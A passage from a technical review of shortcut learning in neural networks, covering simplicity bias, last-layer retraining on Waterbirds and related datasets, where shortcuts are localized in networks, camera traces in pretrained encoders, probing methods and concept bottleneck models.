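after a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are not too small. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. An earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow had shown that a network of this kind learns exclusive-or in about the same number of steps when there is no shortcut. The added bit therefore prevents the network from learning something that it would otherwise have learned by then. The theorem does not cover longer training.

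The theorem also requires a small learning rate, small starting weights, more than about log⁵(d) neurons and batches much larger than d·log⁶(d)/θ². The most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the minority share has to vanish as the dimension grows and cannot be fixed, even at 1%. The proof requires the shortcut to keep growing until γ reaches about log log d, when the error on a majority example is about 1/log(d). If λ were larger than this error, the minority examples would reverse the growth. Only the last phase requires this condition, and the analysis of the first two also holds for a constant λ.

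LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate the phases with a simulation that uses d = 100, λ = 0.1, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05, starting weights of size 0.01 and batches of 5,000. Some shortcut weights first bounce off zero as their signs align. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially before slowing down, while the core weights remain suppressed. This happens even though each batch contains about 500 minority examples, which serve as counterexamples to the shortcut. The simulation agrees with the theory despite being well outside the theorem's conditions, since ten neurons is far fewer than log⁵(100), which is about 2,000. This suggests that the mechanism is more general than the proof, but it doesn't test the theorem.

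### When the minority share stays constant

For larger values of λ, the evidence is preliminary but more encouraging. In further simulations, the shortcut weights overshot the point where the two groups balance and then shrank. This weakened the suppression, and around step 500 several neurons learned the core feature. Eventually the network classified both groups perfectly, but it retained the shortcut. The neurons had split into one set with large core weights and another with large shortcut weights. Qiu, Kuang and Goel had earlier reported both the retained shortcut and the separate subnetworks in experiments. The split also supports the premise of last-layer retraining, that a network can contain the core feature even if its predictions rely mainly on the shortcut.

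LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with a single neuron. The shortcut levels off at the margin γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). If the core weight has a small size c at that point, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

τ* = ln(√γ*/c) / (2λ(1 − λ)·γ*)

measured in units of 1/η. For c = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

| Minority share λ | Margin γ* | Core signal left (0.5 at the start) | Time to overtake τ* |
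|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.180 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 571 |

In this model, the core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed λ, but this takes a very long time when exceptions are rare. The predicted times are too short. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first row corresponds to about 370 steps, yet the core weights remained suppressed in the simulated run with λ = 0.1. The model omits the shortcut's effect on which neurons are active, which probably explains much of the difference.

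All of this concerns networks with one hidden layer, binary inputs, one core feature and one shortcut. A real image contains many of each.

### Training as a game between examples

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a similar view of early training using a different approach in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They argue that the network first learns the features that explain the most variation in the inputs. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, colour explained 25.43% of the variation between images, while digit class explained 16.61%.

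The real gap is probably much wider. One class is 90% red and the other 90% green, so their average images differ in colour by 0.8 times as much as the average red and green images do. Colour alone would therefore give the digit classes about 0.8² × 25.43 = 16.3 points. If colour and shape contribute independently to the average image, shape explains less than one percent.

For the rest of training, Li and colleagues model each example as a player with two strategies, training a subnetwork for the core feature or training one for the shortcut. An example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. An example's loss falls most when the others in its batch push the network in the same direction. If every update uses the whole dataset, a few core-strategy examples have almost no influence, and under the model's assumptions all examples end up with the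 shortcut strategy. In small random batches, even one core-strategy example makes up a noticeable share of its batch, and the model predicts that the core strategy eventually takes over.

Both accounts hold that networks learn the shortcut first and that separate parts of the network represent the two features. Li and colleagues assume this separation, whereas in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations it emerged from training. The accounts cover different conditions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about small batches. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches and still learned the shortcut, but their theorem requires very large batches, which average out most of the randomness, and covers a limited training time, while Li and colleagues' game describes the long run.

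Experimental support for the effect of batch size is limited to a single comparison on a simple task, Colored MNIST with added noise. Training with batches of 128 gave 98.06% accuracy on ordinary test data, and full-batch training gave 97.10%. The gradients for individual examples grouped them by digit class after small-batch training and by colour after full-batch training. These results fit the prediction.

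### What counts as simple

All these explanations amount to the claim that networks learn simple features first. The claim is circular if the only evidence that a feature is simple is that a network learned it first. Some definitions come close to this circularity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability. They define availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its statistics would justify, so models prefer available features by definition.

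Their experiments avoid the problem by setting availability in advance. They generated data from two hidden features and made one easier to extract by multiplying its size in the input. They compared each network's reliance on that feature with that of the best possible classifier, which also uses both features. When the core feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, a network with a hidden layer relied too heavily on the shortcut if the shortcut was 64 times as large. The bias increased with network depth. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a standard network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive.

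Linear models showed little of this bias. Hermann and colleagues' two features were distinct, so a linear model with enough training can compensate for their sizes. Size mattered in the earlier regression because the shortcut was an exact copy of the concept.

Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces also doesn't depend on what the network ends up using, and neither does the zero correlation of each exclusive-or bit with the label. But these measures require features that somebody has already isolated, and nobody knows how many linear pieces it takes to recognise a bone spur. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define, because there was no general definition of a feature.

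Other measures depend on the training data or on the trained network. Lim and colleagues measure availability by how closely a feature matches the directions that a network learns fastest. In their linear model, a direction becomes faster to learn when more examples cluster along it, so the same scanner trace would become more available if more patients went through that scanner. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, argue that networks favour shortcuts because shortcuts are easy to compress. They added a small blue patch to most pictures of blond people and found that a classifier with a narrower hidden layer concentrated more on the patch. But they judged what the network had compressed by examining the network after training, so this evidence is less independent.

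The most direct attempt to predict a network's choice is by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They measure a feature's complexity by training networks on data in which every other feature is shuffled. As the number of examples grows, the loss on new examples falls towards a final level. The total excess loss along the way, in bits, is the cost of learning the feature. The predicted choice is the feature with the smallest sum of learning cost and remaining label uncertainty over N examples. The switch from shortcut to core feature should therefore come at

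N* = (learning cost of core − learning cost of shortcut) / (loss per example with shortcut − loss per example with core)

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to learn, and the core feature takes 1,000 but predicts the label perfectly. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, so the switch to the core feature comes at about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 11,000.

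Marty and colleagues tested such predictions on a variant of Colored MNIST by varying the reliability and complexity of the features. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually instead of all at once. They also added a hard-to-learn shortcut, a watermark drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit, but with more data they switched to the watermark, which predicted the label better. So a shortcut does not have to be simple, and collecting more data of the same kind can increase reliance on it.

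This measure is not circular, because it comes from data in which the features do not compete. But "simple" here means that a particular network can learn the feature from few examples, and another architecture or a pretrained network could rank the same features differently. The theory predicts which feature wins but does not explain why one is easier to learn. The exclusive-or analysis explains this for one special case.

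In medical images, it is hard to test which features a network learns first because the features are hard to isolate. Training Badgeley and colleagues' scanner classifier again with fewer films would show how quickly a network learns to identify the scanner. A similar test is possible for any sign that radiologists can label, but not for an unknown concept, so nobody can tell in advance whether a network would learn that concept before or after the scanner's traces.

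## What the trained network represents, and what drives its predictions

When a network follows a shortcut, the core feature may be missing from its representation, or it may be present but have too little weight in the last layer. Networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first, which is compatible with both cases. Retraining the last layer is enough to repair the model if the core feature is only outweighed, but if it is missing, the feature extractor needs retraining too.

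### Birds with and without backgrounds

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the background is the shortcut. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The majority groups are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the minority groups are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

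The birds and backgrounds come from separate pictures, so an experimenter can change the correlation between them or remove the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did both in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They started with ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on several versions of the data. They then tested each resulting network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

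| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with label in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained on data with no exceptions to the shortcut, and its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary images was below 50%. But with the backgrounds removed it scored 94%, nearly matching the network trained on birds alone, so it had the information it needed to recognise the birds.

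The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored just 75.2% on ordinary images, probably because their backgrounds were absent from its training data. Low worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the background can outweigh the bird. Suppose a waterbird contributes +2 and a land background −3. The total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird", but on a grey background the bird's +2 leads it to predict "waterbird". This effect is not specific to backgrounds, because it also appeared when they reversed the task and trained the network to classify the background, with the bird as the shortcut. After training with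 a 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

### Retraining the last layer

If the score is a sum that gives the background too much weight, refitting the weights should correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network by ERM. They then discard the last layer, keep the extractor fixed, and fit a logistic regression from the representation to the label on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so the regression gives it no weight. An L1 penalty sets many of the weights to zero, and the final layer averages ten fits on different balanced subsets.

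This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training mix of groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the type of bird when the two usually match.

Retraining the last layer on balanced examples worked even when the extractor had never seen a minority example. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The balanced examples in these runs came from training data that the extractor had not used. When the extractor had already trained on the examples used to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. A likely reason is that once a network has memorised minority examples, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did, their representations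 contain clues that new examples lack.

On Waterbirds, the network learned most of its bird features from ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds, rather than from the biased data. A last layer fitted to the ImageNet features scored 88.7% without any further training of the extractor. When training started from random weights, ERM scored 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. The 94% on grey backgrounds therefore mostly shows that training on biased data did not destroy the features the network already had. CelebA, which has far more images, provides better evidence of learning from biased data. There, retraining the last layer of a network trained from random weights raised its score from 39.8% to 85.0%.

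In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to compare representations. Group DRO uses group labels during training to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It scored 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained both models' last layers, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of the improvement from group labels therefore came from better weighting of the features.

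### When the core feature is lost

Each Dominoes image has a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, above a harder picture that determines the label: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on these images from random weights. When the upper digit agreed with the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture, matching the total reliance on the simple feature that Shah and colleagues had reported. When it agreed in 95% or 99% of images, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the lower halves alone. At 100%, this still worked well for the 7s and 9s and the clothes, but it failed for cars and trucks.

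A control experiment makes the successes at 100% correlation less impressive. A network was trained on the upper digits only, and a new last layer was then fitted on the full images. It reached 92.5% accuracy on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, although its extractor was never trained on coats or cars. General-purpose features, such as edge and stroke detectors, are enough to reach these accuracies. Of the networks trained with a 100% correlation, only the one for 7s and 9s clearly beat this baseline, with 99%. For clothes and vehicles, there is no evidence that the extractor learned anything about the core feature in training.

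The loss can also be partial. In a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, a network trained without any correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. This is how ERM and retraining compare as the correlation gets stronger:

| Colour agrees with label | ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
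| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

ERM's accuracy collapses long before its representation degrades. But at 99.5% and above, a linear layer can no longer recover some of the information about shape.

In these tasks the core feature determines the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, examined what happens when it doesn't. In their model the label is a core signal plus noise of variance η_c², and the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance η_s². A two-layer linear network trained by ERM ends up with the core signal and the shortcut in the proportions α and 1 − α, where

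α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

Suppose the network has one internal feature, with η_c² = 1 and η_s² = 0.25. Then α = 0.2, so the feature is 20% core signal and 80% shortcut. On new data the shortcut contains only its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5. To restore the core signal to full size, the new last layer must multiply the feature by 5, which turns the shortcut's contribution into noise with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. A smaller multiplier would reduce this noise but leave the core signal below full size.

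Ye and colleagues prove that if the noise in the core feature, η_c, is below the noise in the shortcut, η_s, the error after retraining eventually comes within a factor of 1 + η_c²/η_s² of the best possible error. If η_c is above η_s, the guarantee no longer applies, and the error can be far above the best. In their experiments on Dominoes with ImageNet features and varying noise, ERM made the representation worse than it had been before training whenever the core feature was noisier than the shortcut. They put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the core feature and 5% for the shortcut, and there ERM mostly doesn't damage the pretrained representation.

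Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on whether a network relies on texture or shape. When the two point to different classes, an ordinary ImageNet network predicts the shape's class in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with the natural textures removed. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

### Features that respond to both

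A last layer has one weight for each feature, so it can separate the concept from the shortcut only if they activate different features or different combinations of features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, checked this on photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant images did. They pasted patches into malignant images for retraining and testing.

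| Group | ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but a different group became the worst, at 77.7%, and average accuracy fell slightly.

Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of them, including neurons that responded only to the patch. Some of the remaining neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a neuron can't remove its response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion, although other neurons might cancel the patch response. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to locate each neuron's response may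 be inaccurate, and that results from one dataset aren't conclusive.

The accuracies raise a further doubt, because after retraining a patch made both kinds of lesion easier to classify, which a mark unrelated to the disease should not do. The new last layer may be distinguishing pasted patches from real ones. All the pasted patches are on malignant lesions and all the real ones are on benign lesions, so this difference would be a new and perfect shortcut. The pasted patches had not misled the original network either, since its accuracy on malignant lesions was the same with and without them. Its poor accuracy on malignant lesions may be due more to the shortage of malignant examples, with 1,914 compared to 14,445 benign ones.

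### Which layers do the damage

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the loss of accuracy caused by a shortcut. They trained networks on "clean" data, where shortcut and label are unrelated, and on "skewed" data, where the two almost always agree, then tested both kinds of network on the same clean test set. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, so the shortcut added 16.1 percentage points of error.

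They then built hybrids, dividing each network into six blocks from the first layer to the last.

- For *encoding*, the first few blocks come from the clean network and the rest train on skewed data. The drop in error, compared with the fully skewed network, measures how much those first blocks normally contribute by making the shortcut available.
- For *forgetting*, the first few blocks come from the skewed network and the rest train on clean data. The remaining excess error, compared with the fully clean network, measures how much core information those first blocks have lost.

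In each case the hybrid and the original network train side by side and share the first blocks at every step, so the later blocks adapt to them gradually, as they would in normal training. Adding one block at a time gives each block's share of the total damage, shown here for ResNet-18 in percent. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and the shortcut is a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner.

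| | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
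| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut and later layers mostly discard the core feature. Networks encode some shortcuts earlier than others. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, 80% of the encoding of the digit shortcut took place in the first two blocks after the initial layer. All four architectures they tried encoded the gender shortcut in CelebA mainly in the block just before the last layer.

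The forgetting rows show that the core feature is mostly outweighed rather than lost. On Waterbirds, a last layer trained on clean data removes 67% of the damage. The other third, about 5.4 points of error, stays in the representation. Across all the pretrained networks and datasets tested, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the damage. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since most of the core information is still available but the last layer doesn't use it.

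In the encoding rows, however, replacing the extractor with a clean one removes more than 99% of the damage on Waterbirds, even when the last layer was trained on skewed images. The last layer relies on the background only when the extractor has made it easy to decode. Replacing either part therefore removes most of the damage, so it makes little sense to attribute the damage to only one of them. No single block accounted for all of it either.

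### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

Broad pretraining gave the Waterbirds network its knowledge of birds. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining on enough varied images would also remove the shortcut problem. It used traces that people can hardly see, such as those left by JPEG compression, resizing or the camera model.

They used two measures. One is a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the trace from the representation. The other, which they call distraction, compares accuracy across two runs of a classifier that labels a test image by finding the training images with the most similar representations. In one run, the training images of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image, and in the other, the images of the wrong classes do. If the representation did not depend on JPEG settings, accuracy would be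 the same in both runs, so the difference measures how much the settings interfere with recognising the content.

ImageNet's classes differ slightly in how their images were compressed. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association between class and compression is 0.047 in the standard collection and 0.067 in the larger one, which has about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger collection were more sensitive to the traces by both measures. The networks' training recipes also differed somewhat, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 different settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied how often images received their class's setting. With no association, the probe could barely predict the JPEG settings. As the association grew, both measures rose, and when it was strong, accuracy on the original images fell.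 The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the experiment had not linked to any class.

Captions cause the same problem as class labels. LAION is a collection of billions of captioned web images, of the kind used to train models such as CLIP, which match images with text. About 40 million images in one version have camera data attached, and these data vary with the subject. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between camera data and subject was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Distraction was highest for the subset with the strongest association and tended to be lowest for the one with the weakest.

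Pretraining on a wide range of images gives a model many core features, but it also introduces shortcuts from the way people take and process photographs. DINO models, which learn from images without labels or captions, are less sensitive to these shortcuts but can still learn them, because traces left by the camera can help a model recognise that two crops come from the same photograph.

Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training considerably reduced sensitivity to these traces. They also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. An extra linear layer, trained after pretraining to hide JPEG settings, made several models less sensitive to other traces too. Such a layer may also help with similar low-level traces, such as the grain of an X-ray scanner, but it wouldn't remove shortcuts such as a patch or a background.

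### Why a successful probe does not show use

In the LAION experiment, distraction changed with the strength of the association, but the probe's accuracy showed no clear pattern. The two measures may not change together because a probe only tests whether someone could read the trace from the representation.

A probe can succeed even when the representation doesn't contain the concept it is testing for. In the earlier example of 1,000 knee patients, 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones went through the mobile scanner. If a network's representation contained only a perfect judgement of severity, a probe could still identify the scanner correctly 80% of the time by answering "mobile" for severe knees and "fixed" for mild ones. It would succeed because severity and scanner are correlated among the patients in the test set. On a test set with equal numbers in all four combinations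 of severity and scanner, the same probe would be right half the time.

A trace that is present in a network does not always affect the output, and the depth of the layer matters. Stojnić and colleagues could identify JPEG settings accurately after the second of ResNet-50's five blocks, whatever the training data. In the deepest blocks, the traces faded in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting clearer in one trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and classes, a difference that a probe on an early layer would have missed.

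A related tool, the *concept activation vector*, is a direction in the representation that points from examples without a concept to examples with it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlated concepts get overlapping directions. In CelebA, for instance, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap, so trying to add a necktie to a generated face may also add facial hair.

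The overlap need not come from the network. Suppose it stores concepts A and B along perpendicular directions a and b of equal length, and that A and B are each ±1, equally often, with correlation ρ. The difference between the average representation with A and without it then points along a + ρb, because examples with A also tend to have B. The direction for B is b + ρa. The cosine of the angle between them is

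2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.5. A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions, so two concepts that the network keeps perfectly separate appear almost fused. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the vectors apart, and the vectors still detect their concepts about as well as before. This makes them better tools for editing one concept at a time, but it imposes separation on the vectors, so it can't reveal whether the network keeps the concepts apart.

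*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses the angle between the directions for sentiment and a shortcut in a model's representation to measure reliance on the shortcut. Singh trained two small language models to judge whether film reviews are positive. In one experiment, nearly all negative reviews were in capitals and nearly all positive ones in lower case. In another, reviews began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" according to their label. Both shortcuts were easy to read from the representation. When case matched the label in 99% of the training data, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 49.0%, from 93.2% without the shortcut, and the sentiment and shortcut directions became aligned. With speaker labels, the two directions stayed almost perpendicular and accuracy fell less.

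Singh concludes that alignment is a better sign of harm than readability, but the results only partly support this. With speaker labels, Llama's accuracy was still about 30 points lower on reviews without the shortcut than on reviews with it. That gap was twice as large as in a third experiment, on word overlap between sentences, even though the directions there were more closely aligned. A shortcut can affect predictions even when its direction is perpendicular to the concept's, because the last layer can add the evidence along both, as the Waterbirds network adds the scores of bird and background.

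### Dividing up a layer's variance

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the label, rather than whether the concept is readable. ICON stands for "independent canonical concepts". The method needs a trained network and a set of examples, separate from the training data, annotated with the concepts. The method has two main steps.

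First, the method uses partial least squares, a standard statistical technique, to find a weighted sum of the layer's features and a weighted sum of the concepts and the label that have the largest possible covariance, with each set of weights scaled to length 1. It subtracts what this pair accounts for, looks for the next pair in the remainder, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Each pair explains a share of the layer's variance, and the rest is the unexplained share.

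Next, it divides each pair's share among the original concepts. It ranks them by their squared weights in the pair and adds them to a regression one at a time in that order, crediting each with only the additional variance it explains. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the scanner has a correlation of 0.6 with the label but no other link to the feature. On its own, the scanner would seem to explain (0.6 × 0.8)² = 23% of the feature's variance. If the label is added first, it explains 64% and the scanner adds nothing.

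This ordering is a convention, because when two variables overlap, the data don't determine which one the shared part belongs to. Rane and colleagues assign it to the stronger variable to limit false alarms. As a result, they can underestimate how much the network uses a shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger variable.

They tested ICON on simulated brain images, where they could find the true importance of each concept by changing it and measuring the effect on the layer. Of 100 possible concepts, only 15 affected the representations. The error measure runs from 0, when a method recovers the true importances exactly, to 1, when it gets them completely wrong. In the penultimate layer, ICON's median-based comparison over 90 networks gave an error of 0.22, against 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. An error of 0.22 is still considerable, since it means that about a fifth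 of the importance is assigned to the wrong concepts. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 for ICON and 0.52 for the best alternative. At the final score, a simpler regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. ICON's main advantage was in handling irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave them grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

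The skin-cancer test used real photographs with an artificial artefact, a dark frame like the view through a microscope. Rane and colleagues first trained a network on images without the frame, so it could not have learned to use it. They then audited this network on test sets in which the frame was more and more closely correlated with melanoma, up to a correlation of 0.94. The linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the frame. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers, on all nine test sets. (The total covers 18 concepts and classes, so an equal division would give each about 5.6%.)

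A method that never flagged a shortcut would also pass this test, so ICON must also flag shortcuts that networks do use. Across ten networks trained with the frame on 0% to 90% of melanomas, the frame's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. ICON found the frame in the early layers of networks with and without the shortcut, because the frame is plainly visible in the images, but it persisted to the output only in the network that relied on it.

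With real brain scans, nobody knows each concept's true importance, so Rane and colleagues checked the results in other ways. One network detected binge drinking with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For another network, which estimated people's age, the probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income. ICON instead attributed 77% of the output's variance to age itself and almost none to the other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained by any concept on the list. A statistical test also found no significant effect of employment status, sex or household income on the output once age and the other main concepts were known.

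ICON detects only linear encoding, so any part of a concept that a layer encodes nonlinearly falls in the unexplained share. Concepts that nobody annotated also fall there, and the method can't distinguish the two cases. ICON is also purely observational, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests, such as the test of dependence they ran on the age network.

### In what sense the information is mixed

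In these experiments, a standard model's representation often keeps concepts and shortcuts distinct enough for a linear layer to separate them, which supports a narrower claim than that the model "cannot distinguish" them. The last layer combines them into a single score, with weights that reflect how useful each was in training. When exceptions to the shortcut are very rare in training, or the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, the representation itself also mixes the two, and new last-layer weights can only partly correct this.

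Nothing in even a well-separated representation marks one direction as a concept and another as a shortcut. That information comes from the balanced set used to retrain the last layer. For the knee X-rays, this set would have equal numbers of severe and mild cases from each scanner. To build it, someone must identify the scanner as the shortcut, but they don't need to identify any sign of arthritis. An unknown concept would keep its weight as long as it predicted severity in the balanced set.

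An audit with ICON can miss a shortcut that nobody has noticed, such as a hospital's habit of positioning painful knees differently. Because the label is one of the audit's variables, the label's share can include any unlisted feature that follows the label closely, whether that feature is an undiscovered sign of disease or an undiscovered fault in the data.

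## What concept labels add, and where they fail

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups works only if someone has identified the shortcut. Concept labels don't require anyone to know the shortcut, but experts must mark the real evidence for the label, such as bone spurs, in each training example.

### Predicting through a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. The first, g, predicts the known concepts from the input x, and the second, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Training requires concept labels, but afterwards the model needs only the input. A radiologist can also correct a predicted concept, for example by removing a bone spur that is really an artefact, and the model then updates its predicted grade.

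There are three ways to train such a model. An independent bottleneck trains f on the true concepts, and a sequential one trains f on the concepts that g predicts. A joint bottleneck trains both parts together on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ goes to zero, the joint bottleneck becomes a standard model.

The design excludes a shortcut as long as g's output does not depend on it. If g(X(s)) = g(X(s′)) for every pair of scanners s and s′, then f(g(X(s))) = f(g(X(s′))) for every f, so ERM cannot train f to use the scanner.

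On knee X-rays with ten radiological concepts, the joint bottleneck had a root mean square error of 0.418 on the severity grade, against 0.441 for a standard model. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so unknown concepts add little information about it. The concept labels also improved the representation. A linear probe on the standard model predicted the concepts with an average error of 0.68, compared with about 0.54 for the bottleneck.

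On photographs of 200 bird species, the independent bottleneck misclassified 24.0% of images and the standard model 17.5%. The linear example, where the label is Y = C + U, shows how a bottleneck loses accuracy. Suppose C and U have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The best prediction from C alone is (1 + r)·C, with a mean squared error of 1 − r². More data cannot reduce this error. The weight on C also differs from its true value of 1 unless r = 0, because C partly stands in for the missing U. If r falls from 0.5 to 0 at another hospital, the error rises from 0.75 to 1.25, whereas a weight of 1 would give an error of 1.

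Wang and colleagues give a medical reason to expect such losses. Clinicians correctly identify the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time. Models have done better, including at other hospitals, which suggests that the models use relevant features missing from the experts' list.

### Two ways to recover the unknown concepts

To recover U, Wang and colleagues add a second channel that runs from the raw input to the prediction. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a whole family of models with such channels. The added channel can supply S as easily as U, so the training procedure has to favour C. Wang and colleagues call their two versions concept credible models, and they make two assumptions about C:

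- *Invariance:* C is counterfactually invariant to S, as bone spurs are to the type of scanner.
- *Redundancy:* S is independent of the label given C. Once a doctor knows the radiological findings, the type of scanner provides no further information about severity.

Nobody can test either assumption without knowing S.

The simpler version, CCM RES, first fits a bottleneck model and then fits a second model, f_x, to the residual, the part of the label that the bottleneck fails to predict:

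f_RES(x) = f_CBM(x) + f_x(x)

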